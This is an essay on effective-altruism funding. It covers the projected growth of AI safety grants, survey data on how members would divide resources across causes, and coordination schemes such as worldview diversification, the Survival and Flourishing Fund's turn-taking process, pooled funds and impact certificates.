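| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Rough estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Increase in its published total from January to June, doubled |
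| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $130m in grants so far and a plan to give $1bn across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Its plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of its planned range |

The total, including smaller funders, would rise from about $550 million to nearly $1.8 billion. Some of these numbers are weak. The $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient Giving has published in two of its funds. To reach $1 billion, Coefficient Giving would have to give about as much to AI safety in 2026 as it gave to all causes in 2025, yet it warned in March that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. Longview's published total rose by $177 million in six months, but a few large gifts could account for much of that. The total would still double if Coefficient Giving's figure stayed at $400 million and the others were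 right.

This growth may well be catching up with a need that funders had neglected. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after what its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called a slow start. He said better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, so the main obstacles were now money and people rather than a lack of useful research directions. Across all of Coefficient Giving's causes, he thought funding still fell well short of the opportunities. In the delay model, a field that grows quickly doesn't overshoot if its needs grow as fast.

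The training programme MATS offers some support for this view. It began as a student side project, which Coefficient Giving funded with $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, so the field seems to have absorbed most of them so far. But MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, which could mean either that good people lack funding or that too many people are trying to enter the field.

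The strongest reason to worry about overshoot is that choosing good grants takes time. If Longview gives $350 million with its 13 staff, each will be responsible for about $27 million, compared with under $5 million if the same number had handled the 2025 grants. Coefficient Giving would go from about $6 million to $14 million for each of its 70 AI staff. But larger grants don't always take longer to assess, and funders can hire. Berger says AI giving might not rise much in 2026 because grantmaker time is scarce, and staff may do more good by helping to start organisations that can use large sums later. A funder that holds back for this reason is less likely to overshoot.

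Berger also admits that he repeatedly expected AI progress to slow. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, and notes that extrapolating this way can drive bubbles. AI did keep advancing quickly during 2026. That supports the case for more safety work, but a funder can't tell from it whether the next grant will do any good.

### Money that has not arrived yet

People started reacting to the wealth of Anthropic's staff well before the company listed its shares. Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that staff sympathetic to effective altruism might soon give billions, so money would do more good before then. He usually gives away half his income and was considering using savings to give more. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. But he noted that Anthropic might fail, that its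 staff might have to wait years to sell shares, or that they might prefer other causes.

One reader guessed that the new gifts might come to $500 million a year over 20 years. Another thought this far too high, because almost nobody gives away half of what they have. A prediction market put the median date for the listing at June 2027, but it happened in November 2026. At the listing price, the seven founders' pledge alone would come to $5.6 billion a year over 20 years. Kaufman was right to expect a lot of money, although this money has been pledged and not yet granted.

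In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) expected the same wave of money and thought it was a great time to move into direct work, meaning jobs in which people work on a problem themselves. This resembles the advice that followed the arrival of Good Ventures' money, and it could go wrong in the same way if thousands of people retrain before charities have jobs for them. MacAskill, however, has recently argued that large donors should invest now and wait for an intelligence explosion before giving most of their money away. Such disagreement makes it less likely that all the money will arrive at once.

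The new wealth could also make an overshoot harder to notice. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* raises the concern that the effects of easy money in 2022 never went away and could grow stronger. A commenter there adds that organisations may avoid anything that could upset donors from the AI industry. A charity that thinks its field has too much money already has little reason to say so, and it has even less when it hopes for a gift from someone who made a fortune in AI.

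Much of this money depends on the price of AI shares. Early in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut about $11 billion from the founders' pledge, more than Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and a falling market has cut the movement's money before. In July 2022 a commenter on Todd's post noted that Open Philanthropy's assets were down about 40 percent, which limited how fast its giving could grow.

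Holding AI shares might give some protection to donors who care mainly about AI risk, since the shares should do well if AI advances quickly and badly if it stalls and safety work becomes less urgent. But the shares could also fall because interest rates rise or investors doubt that AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices. AI safety charities could then lose donations while AI kept improving. Malaria charities don't have even this partial protection, since a fall in AI shares doesn't reduce the number of children who need treatment.

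## What members say the allocation should be and what it is

It is hard to judge whether AI safety has too much money without some idea of how much it should have. Effective altruists don't agree on an answer, but researchers have asked both ordinary members and leaders of the movement's organisations how they would divide its resources. Most of the questions didn't distinguish money from labour, which matters a lot because the community's money and its people go to very different causes.

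### Resources in 2019

Todd's estimate for 80,000 Hours covers 2019. For money, he added up about $416 million in grants and donations, most of it from Open Philanthropy. For labour, he used a survey in which highly engaged members named the causes they worked on. To combine the two, he guessed that a year of a member's work was worth $100,000. The last column of the table gives the ideal split according to people who attended a 2020 coordination meeting of the movement's organisations.

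| Cause | Money, 2019 | Labour, 2019 | Combined | Leaders' ideal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| AI risk | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Movement building, rationality and research on priorities | 6% | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Broad longtermist work | almost none | under 5% | 1% | 9% |

Broad longtermist work means improving humanity's prospects in general ways, such as helping institutions make better decisions. It had the largest shortfall relative to what the leaders wanted. An unusually high share of the people at the meeting worked for longtermist organisations, which may have influenced the answers.

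Todd warned that his price for labour could be wrong by a factor of ten. At $10,000 a year, global health's share of the total would have been 42 percent. At $1 million it would have been 11 percent, close to what the leaders wanted. AI risk's share would have been between 10 and 17 percent, so it has a shortfall at any price in that range. Leaders surveyed in 2024 valued a typical junior recruit to the community at about $2 million over a lifetime and a senior one at about $7.3 million. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly $100,000 to $365,000 a year. At $365,000, global health's share would have been 18 percent.

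Todd applied 80,000 Hours' tie-breaker to these figures and advised undecided people to lean away from global health. But the excess there was entirely in money, since only 6 percent of the most engaged members worked on global health, below the leaders' 9 percent. His advice may still have been right. Most of the money paid for things like bednets, which don't need effective altruists to deliver them, so other causes may have needed people more.

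### Surveys of the ideal split

The table groups the answers from five surveys into broad categories. Most rows add up to less than 100 because the table leaves out movement building and other causes.

| Who answered | Number of people | Longtermist work, including AI | AI alone | People alive today | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2020 | not released | 50% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Leaders, August 2023 | 38 | 74% | 47% | 14% | 12% |
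| Members, December 2023 to January 2024 | about 600 | 39% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| Leaders, 2024 | 25 | 45% | 27% | 23% | 24% |
| Members, 2024 | about 1,850 | 35% | not asked | 37% | 24% |

In August 2023, the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who work on the movement as a whole, asked what its work should be "in service of" over the next five years. This wording probably raised the figure for AI, since respondents could count a student group that recruits AI researchers as AI work. The organisers advised against putting much weight on the answers. One respondent thought the right split for money would be very different from the right split for the thousand most engaged members.

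A few months later, a follow-up to the main EA Survey asked ordinary members. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that respondents would on average give 29.7 percent to global health, 23.2 percent to AI risk, 18.7 percent to farm animals, 16 percent to other existential risks, 5.1 percent to wild animals and 7.3 percent to everything else. Respondents couldn't choose movement building, which the leaders in 2020 had given almost a quarter. About 600 people took part, but many skipped some of the questions.

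Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, questioned 25 people at the 2024 forum. Besides the broad question in the table, it asked how the community should divide its money among specific causes. The average answers were 26.8 percent for AI, 15.7 percent for global health, 14.7 percent for farm animals, 10.2 percent for building the movement and related communities, and 8.2 percent for biosecurity. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 percent. People had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

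The leaders' average for AI thus went from 28 percent to 47 percent and back to 27 percent. This probably reflects differences in the questions and the guests rather than leaders changing their minds twice. The 2024 guests differed because that forum was particularly concerned with the movement's brand and funding. A gap of a few percentage points between any of these averages and actual spending therefore means little.

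The largest of these surveys was the 2024 EA Survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the average shares as 35.0 percent for longtermist causes, 36.6 percent for people alive today, 24.3 percent for animals and 10.0 percent for other causes. These add up to 105.9 percent, possibly because many people left "other" blank and the analysts averaged only the answers given. If about six in ten left it blank, counting the blanks as zero would bring the total to 100. Scaling all four shares down instead gives about 33, 35, 23 and 9 percent. Highly engaged members wanted more for longtermist causes (38.9 percent) and less for people alive today (29.6 percent).

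There seems to be no newer survey on the ideal split, even though the forum met in 2025 and Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) wrote it a memo on the state of effective giving. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there hadn't been a survey that year. So all of these preferences predate the advances in AI during 2026, and members may now want AI to get a larger share.

### Where the money and the people are

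In January 2026, a fundraiser for animal charities compared recent grants with the surveys and concluded that animal advocacy received about 7 percent of the money, while members and leaders wanted it to receive 18 to 24 percent. Readers pointed out that AI also received less than people wanted. Only global health received more than people wanted, at over twice the share leaders favored.

Moore counts a wider range of funders, who together moved about $2 billion in 2025. The next table shows these figures beside the ideal splits from 2024. The labour column is based on answers from roughly 630 people in the 2024 EA Survey who worked for the movement's organisations or directly on a cause. Each could name several causes, and the column leaves out movement building and research on priorities, which received a quarter of all mentions.

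| | Members' ideal | Leaders' ideal | Money, 2025 | Labour, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes and catastrophic risks | 33% | 45% | 30% | 58% |
| Global health and other help for people alive today | 35% | 23% | 52% | 16% |
| Animals | 23% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Other | 9% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

Global health gets much more of the money than members want it to have, but less than half the labour they want. Longtermist causes get almost exactly the share of money that members want and far more of the labour. Animal welfare is the only cause that gets less of both than members want.

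Whether AI has a shortfall therefore depends on what one counts. AI safety grants came to about $550 million in 2025, roughly a quarter of Moore's total, which is about the share both members and leaders wanted. If these grants grow in 2026 as much as funders expect, AI will pass that share unless funding for other causes grows just as fast. AI still has too little money according to the leaders' 2023 answers, and too many people according to the members' 2024 answers.

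Moore's percentages are rough, and the table uses shares calculated from the separate figures for different funders. Other counts differ from Moore's even for a single funder. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that longtermist causes now dominate the movement, using data from the grants website that Foerster built. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, it counts nearly $490 million (58 percent) for long-term and existential risk and about $150 million (18 percent) for global health. Moore's estimates are about 50 and 35 percent.

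Grants that GiveWell recommends may explain part of the difference, because a database has to list them under one organisation or the other. Rubens deducted them from Open Philanthropy's total in *Historical EA funding data* to avoid counting them twice. Even with Jacobin's lower figure, global health would have more than 40 percent of the $2 billion.

The labour figures have a similar problem. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, observes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, and that it is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes. People who join this way may never answer an EA Survey, but they can fill the same jobs as people who do. The table therefore probably understates the imbalance between people working on AI and people working on animals.

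If the members' average ideal split reflected the true importance of each cause, and returns were logarithmic as in the two-cause model, the 2025 split would do as much good as 87 percent of the same money divided the way members wanted. Most of the loss comes from underfunding animal welfare. Based on the ratio of each cause's ideal share to its actual share, another dollar for animal welfare would do four to five times as much good as another dollar for global health.

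### Why the money doesn't match the surveys

The simplest explanation for the gap is that survey respondents don't control most of the money. Coefficient Giving supplied about two thirds of the grants in the January comparison and about half of Moore's wider total, so the split largely reflects what Coefficient Giving and its main donors want. Moore's figures make it possible to test this.

| | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell's other donors | All other funders |
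|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in 2025 | about $1bn | about $490m | about $490m |
| Global health | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| Catastrophic risks | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Animals | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Climate and other | 5% | 0% | 30% |

Coefficient Giving gives a smaller share of its money to global health than the rest of the movement does, and a larger share to animals. Without it, global health would have about 70 percent of the money and animals about 5 percent. The January figures are consistent with this. If Coefficient Giving supplied two thirds of the grants and gave 9 percent of its money to farm animals, the other funders must have given about 3 percent of theirs for the overall figure to be 7 percent. So Coefficient Giving has been raising the overall share for animals towards what members want, though it is still below that level.

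To bring animals up to 23 percent by itself, Coefficient Giving would have to spend about 41 percent of its budget on them. But it isn't trying to match any target share. Berger writes in his letter for the organisation that it has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. Its influence may shrink soon. Pollard describes a pledge by the founders of Anthropic, and if they gave away even 1 percent a year of the $112 billion they have promised, they would give about as much as Coefficient Giving does now.

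Donors who have little to do with the movement better explain the excess in global health. GiveWell raised about $490 million in 2025 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, and probably very little of that came from people who answer EA Surveys. Without that $490 million, global health's share drops from 52 percent to 37, almost exactly what members wanted.

Todd noticed the same thing in the 2019 figures, and hoped other causes would catch up without global health losing money. That seems right, because a donor who gives to malaria charities after being convinced by GiveWell's evidence may be unwilling to fund AI research or chicken welfare, so the movement can't reallocate his gift. Members can still take his gift into account when deciding where to give their own money.

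This doesn't explain the low share for animals, which would be only 10 percent even without GiveWell's donors. Some members say they give directly to animal charities that the funding databases don't track. Those gifts would have to total about $400 million a year to raise the share to 23 percent. That is hard to believe, since all the funders in the last column of the table together gave only $490 million.

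### When a cause is everyone's second choice

Another explanation is that animal welfare is many people's second choice. Suppose every member of a community thinks AI risk should get 60 percent of its resources and animal welfare 40 percent. If each member gives only to her first choice, AI risk gets everything and animal welfare gets nothing.

The same thing can happen when members disagree. Say half of them want 60 percent for AI risk, 30 for animals and 10 for global health, while the other half want 60 for global health, 30 for animals and 10 for AI risk. On average they want 35 percent each for AI risk and global health and 30 percent for animals. If they all back their first choice, the split is 50/50 between AI risk and global health, and animals again get nothing, even though their share is the only one both halves agree on.

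Donors can avoid this by dividing their own gifts in the proportions they want for the whole community. A gap-filler who sees the 100/0 split would give everything to animals, which works as long as few others do the same. People can't easily divide a career, but they could choose at random, with a 40 percent chance of working on animals.

Elsey and Moss's data allow a rough test. They estimate that about half of members would give global health their largest share, alone or tied. About 37 percent would do so for AI risk, 20 percent for farm animals, 15 percent for other existential risks and 2 to 3 percent for wild animals. Scaling these figures to add up to 100 shows roughly how resources would be divided if all members had equal resources and backed only their top cause. Both columns leave out "other" causes.

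| | Average share wanted | Share if everyone backed only their top cause |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 32% | 40% |
| AI risk | 25% | 30% |
| Farm animals | 20% | 16% |
| Other existential risks | 17% | 12% |
| Wild animals | 6% | 2% |

If people backed only their first choice, the share going to animals as a whole would drop from about 26 percent to 18. That explains less than half of the gap between 26 percent and the 8 percent they actually receive. It also can't explain a shortage of money for AI, since AI's share would rise.

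Members' ratings in the 2024 survey fit the explanation less well. About 21 percent rated animal welfare as the top priority, compared with 15 percent for biosecurity. More people put biosecurity near the top, however, so it is a clearer example of a second choice than animal welfare. Yet biosecurity received 9 percent of mentions in the labour figures, close to the 8 percent of financial resources that leaders wanted for it.

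Something else must be holding animal welfare back. The fundraiser who made the January comparison thinks it is harder to persuade donors to help chickens than to help people. Others suggest that caring about farm animals makes people uncomfortable about what they eat, or that people contribute by giving up meat instead of giving money. One reader thought it was hard to build a long and respected career in animal advocacy, so experienced people move to causes with better jobs. These are guesses, though the last fits the labour figures.

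Preferences have also changed faster than budgets. In 2019, animal welfare received slightly more funding than leaders at the time thought ideal. Its funding grew from about $55 million that year to about $150 million in 2025, but total giving grew almost fivefold, so its share fell. Over the same period, the share people wanted for it rose.

### Whether an average opinion is worth following

One reader objected to the January comparison, arguing that the movement shouldn't divide its money democratically. Many members have spent little time comparing causes, and running an organisation doesn't make someone good at comparing them either. If the aim is to do the most good, the people with the best judgement should decide, even if the average member would choose differently.

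This seems right, and the averages have other weaknesses. If half the community wants 80 percent for AI risk and the other half wants 20, the average is 50, which nobody wants. Answering a survey also doesn't require people to give anything up, as donating does. And someone who wants animals to get a quarter of all resources can consistently give everything to AI safety if she thinks it is even further below its proper share.

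The figures can still show a coordination failure even if the average member is wrong about causes. In the 60/40 example, every member would prefer a different result, and they could reach it by dividing their gifts differently. If animals in fact deserve only 10 percent, the members would still have failed to act on what they believe.

Most of the excess in global health isn't a failure of this kind, since it comes from donors who want to fund global health. It also isn't a failure if Coefficient Giving has considered what members want and disagrees with them. Animal welfare is the most plausible example of such a failure, because members and leaders gave it almost the same share in 2024 while disagreeing about the other causes. But a year earlier, a different group of leaders wanted it to get only 12 percent.

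A survey could settle part of this by also asking each person how she divided her own donations last year, and how she would have divided them if everyone else had followed her ideal split. If people who want a quarter of the money to go to animals give animals almost nothing, and would have given more if others had too, the gap is a coordination failure. If they already give a quarter, the gap comes from people with other priorities and more money.

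## Whether coordination needs institutions or only better individual reasoning

If animals get too little money because each member gives only to her first choice, members could correct this themselves by dividing their gifts differently. But each would need up-to-date figures on where the money goes, and would have to guess how many others were about to do the same. Some funders have instead set up arrangements for dividing a whole group's money.

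### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did not put everything into the cause it thought best. It uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens. If each hen then has two years of life that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation needed about $100 to save one year of human life. So the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the foundation if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and no good if hens don't matter.

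Open Philanthropy chose worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. Karnofsky defends this partly by appealing to diminishing returns. He guesses that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if it goes to the best one and 1 unit if it goes to any other. Spreading the money equally does 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best worldview does 10. Concentrating would do more good if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is far better, and in his hen example the ratio is far above nine unless hens matter very little.

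Another of his arguments needs no common scale. In it, ten people with different values don't yet know which of them will control a large fortune. If the rich one spends everything on her own cause, she gets 2 units of good by her values and the others get nothing by theirs. Each person has a one in ten chance of being rich, so each expects 0.2 units. If they agree that whoever is rich will fund all ten causes equally, each gets 1 unit for certain. All ten should want this deal before they know who will be rich, even though the rich person will give up half of what she could have had.

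*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, gives moral disagreement as the most compelling reason for it, since there may be no shared scale for comparing human and animal suffering. The organisation now works with four worldviews, which emphasise measurable gains in wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It generally divides money by how credible it finds each one, but says it has no precise formula. It also thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

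This policy protects funding for causes that decision-makers rank second. If Coefficient Giving's leaders all ranked animal welfare second and funded only their favourite cause, animal welfare would lose about $100 million a year. But the policy does little to correct errors that decision-makers share, because the same few people judge the credibility of all four worldviews. It can also hide waste, because without a common scale nobody can show that another million dollars would do more good in a different budget. An old split can therefore last long after returns have changed.

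### Taking turns, $1,000 at a time

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lets several judges disagree. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve of these judges, called "recommenders". Each rates how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, depending on how much that applicant already has. They then discuss and revise their ratings. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, and his ratings determine how much money each one directs.

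In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) draws on his time as a recommender to explain the last step. A program cycles through the recommenders until the money runs out. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant where, by her own ratings, it would do the most good given all the grants so far.

Suppose two recommenders, Ines and Omar, each have $300,000 to give, $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much good each thinks an applicant's first, second and third $100,000 would do.

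| | AI safety lab | Vaccine project | Policy group | Forecasting site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10, 8, 1 | 6, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Omar | 9, 7, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |

Ines goes first and gives to the AI safety lab. Omar values the lab's second $100,000 at 7, more than he expects from anything else, so he gives to the lab too. Both now think the lab has nearly all it can use. In the next two rounds, Ines gives to the vaccine project and Omar gives to the policy group.

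| How they decide | AI safety lab | Vaccine project | Policy group | Forecasting site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, without seeing each other's grants | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Taking turns | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Together, using the average of their ratings | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Taking turns prevents duplicate giving. It also favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over applicants that everyone quite likes, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund intends. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) notes that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 that year even though two recommenders publicly opposed the grant. To give some weight to broad support, the fund adds a simulated recommender that uses the average ratings. In 2025 this recommender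 directed about a tenth of the money.

The procedure doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. If Omar pretends that the lab's first two grants are worth only 3 and 2, Ines will pay for both, and Omar can fund the policy group twice and the forecasting site once. The total rises from 27 to 31 by his true ratings but falls from 29 to 28 by hers. Mowshowitz openly did something related when he gave low ratings to programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected others to rate them highly. If every recommender did this, a programme they all liked could get nothing.

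Copying also remains a problem. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge, and even when he looked closely at one, he mostly just spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project, or when he could verify excellent work. He admits this favours insiders. If several recommenders trust the same person, their separate ratings may amount to one judgement.

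In 2025 the fund recommended $34.3 million in grants. About $29 million (86 percent) went to AI organisations and about $2.6 million (7 to 8 percent) to biosecurity. The procedure can stop recommenders from all funding the same AI organisation, but the balance between causes still depends heavily on which recommenders Tallinn trusts. Three recommenders in a track meant to emphasise freedom directed $14 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million. They supplied nearly all of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that had received $54,000 the year before. For 2026 the fund added separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare, and human enhancement and empowerment.

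An annual round is slow, so the fund also lets a group of "speculation granters" send money as soon as an application arrives. If the recommenders later rate a grant highly, its granter gets that money back, and sometimes more, to give again. By the end of the 2025 round, these granters had paid out about $6.2 million of the recommended total. They had also paid some organisations a combined $0.6 million more than the recommenders thought right.

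### Pooled funds

Most donors can't spend weeks comparing applicants, but they can give to a fund. The managers of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, for example, see many applications and can check what each group has already raised, so their donors' money doesn't all go to the same group. But each donor still has to choose a cause, and if everyone gives to the fund for her favourite, a cause that many donors rank second and none ranks first gets nothing.

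Pooling also makes many gifts depend on the judgement of a few evaluators. Moore estimates very roughly that 86,000 donors gave through the movement's network in 2025, and counts only nine public evaluators and grantmakers with at least three full-time staff on that work. If one of them overrates a programme, thousands of donors make the same mistake.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides each donation among eight other funds. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2 percent of the movement's research on priorities compares particular opportunities across causes. The rest either compares whole causes or looks for the best opportunities within one. With so few comparisons of opportunities across causes, a good opportunity can go unfunded when its cause's budget is too low.

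The fund's staff estimate how much good each of the eight funds does per dollar and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more money. They convert the results into years of human life, using various weights for animals, the distant future and risk. Rethink Priorities uses 14 worldviews, each with a probability. Under a worldview in which an AI catastrophe soon has a 30 percent probability, for example, every fund that doesn't work on AI risk loses 30 percent of its score. The staff then combine the scores by several methods, one of which treats the worldviews as parties to a bargain.

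This addresses the second-choice problem and makes assumptions easy to challenge, as readers soon showed. A staff member conceded that the best figures they could find for campaigns against cages were averages of past spending, although the fund needs the returns on additional spending. She had cut one estimate by 70 percent as a rough guess at the difference between the two. When another reader asked about effects more than 500 years away, staff confirmed that giving them any meaningful weight can make catastrophic-risk funds dominate a worldview's scores. Some of the 14 worldviews give the far future no weight, which softens this effect, but staff also choose how probable each worldview is.

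A few people can share the same error. A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement worried that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while none seemed to specialise in global health. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from the organisations behind six of the eight funds, though it assesses the funds independently. It is less confident in how it divides money among AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity than in the rest of its split, so the fund offers little help to someone choosing between AI risk and pandemics.

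Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed just over $700,000, less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving moves in a year. The fund used a split worked out for a $200 million budget. A donor who wanted $700,000 to do the most good according to one worldview would usually put it all where the marginal return was highest. Spreading the money makes sense as a compromise among worldviews, or if the fund expects to grow quickly.

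### Paying for results

Certificates of impact would spread decisions among many more people. As 80,000 Hours explains, someone who has done some good can issue a certificate for it and auction the certificate to donors. Investors can pay for a project beforehand in return for its certificate, which they can sell if the project succeeds.

Say a researcher needs $20,000 and every grantmaker has turned her down. An investor thinks the researcher has a 25 percent chance of success and expects a foundation to pay $120,000 for the certificate if she succeeds. The investor's expected return is $30,000, so he provides the $20,000. This reduces delay, because the researcher can start before any grantmaker is convinced. It also rewards people for acting on their own evidence instead of copying others, since an investor who backs what everyone already likes must pay a high price.

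But investors will try to predict what the foundation will pay for, which may differ from what does good. If the foundation overrates AI projects, investors will overvalue them too. An investor also needs the foundation to have money later. If she thinks the chance of that is only 50 percent, her expected payment is $15,000 and she won't invest. And if a charity's founder and funder can both truthfully claim all of its impact, they have to agree on who sells what.

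Harmful projects are a more serious problem. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to prevent an outbreak or to cause a worse one. The investor profits in the first case and loses only her stake in the second, so she may fund an experiment that nobody should run. Buyers could refuse to buy certificates for projects that were reckless when they began, but this would deter investors only if they believed the buyers would refuse.

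Mowshowitz reports little enthusiasm so far for paying for past successes on the necessary scale. In early 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten planned to sell shares in projects that its own grants programme had not funded. According to Scene Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, the blog had lined up five potential buyers, three of them parts of EA Funds, and investors' profits had to go to charity for legal reasons. Investors therefore couldn't profit personally from judging projects correctly, and a handful of grantmakers would still have decided what success was worth.

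### The case for leaving decisions dispersed

People near a project often know things that a central evaluator can't learn in an hour. A donor who has worked with a founder for two years may know that she finishes what she starts. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors specialise and swap what they learn, so that a donor who knows health charities can advise one who knows another field. Donors can do this without a common budget.

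Dispersed funders can also correct each other's mistakes. Suppose each funder has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. With one funder, 30 percent of good projects go unfunded. With five who judge independently, only about 0.2 percent do. If all five follow the same evaluator, the figure returns to 30 percent, so the benefit depends on the number of independent judgements.

The same independence is dangerous when a project could do serious harm, because a single mistaken funder can pay for it. Funders should therefore consult each other before supporting risky biological research, but needn't before funding another malaria programme.

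Shared records can provide much of the benefit of an institution without shared decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. Other donors can see from these figures that SecureBio needs money and roughly when it will have enough. If several donors fill the gap at once, they will give too much, so the fund's request that they report large gifts matters as much as the list. Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* discusses plans by Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong to build a better platform for the turn-taking procedure. Donors who used such a platform to see each other's grants, while keeping their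 own ratings, could avoid duplication without all relying on the same judgement.

Shared records don't help when people's values conflict and each gains by leaving the common project to others. 80,000 Hours suggests contracts, penalties and reputation as remedies. Reputation takes the least effort to set up, and may be enough among a few foundations that deal with each other every year. It is weaker among thousands of donors who never meet, and they are more likely to need a fund or a binding pledge.

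All these arrangements divide money rather than assign people to jobs. Funders influence careers by deciding which organisations can hire, but the biology graduate still has to choose among the vacancies herself. Even a hiring manager who knows who else has applied can serve as an institution for her.
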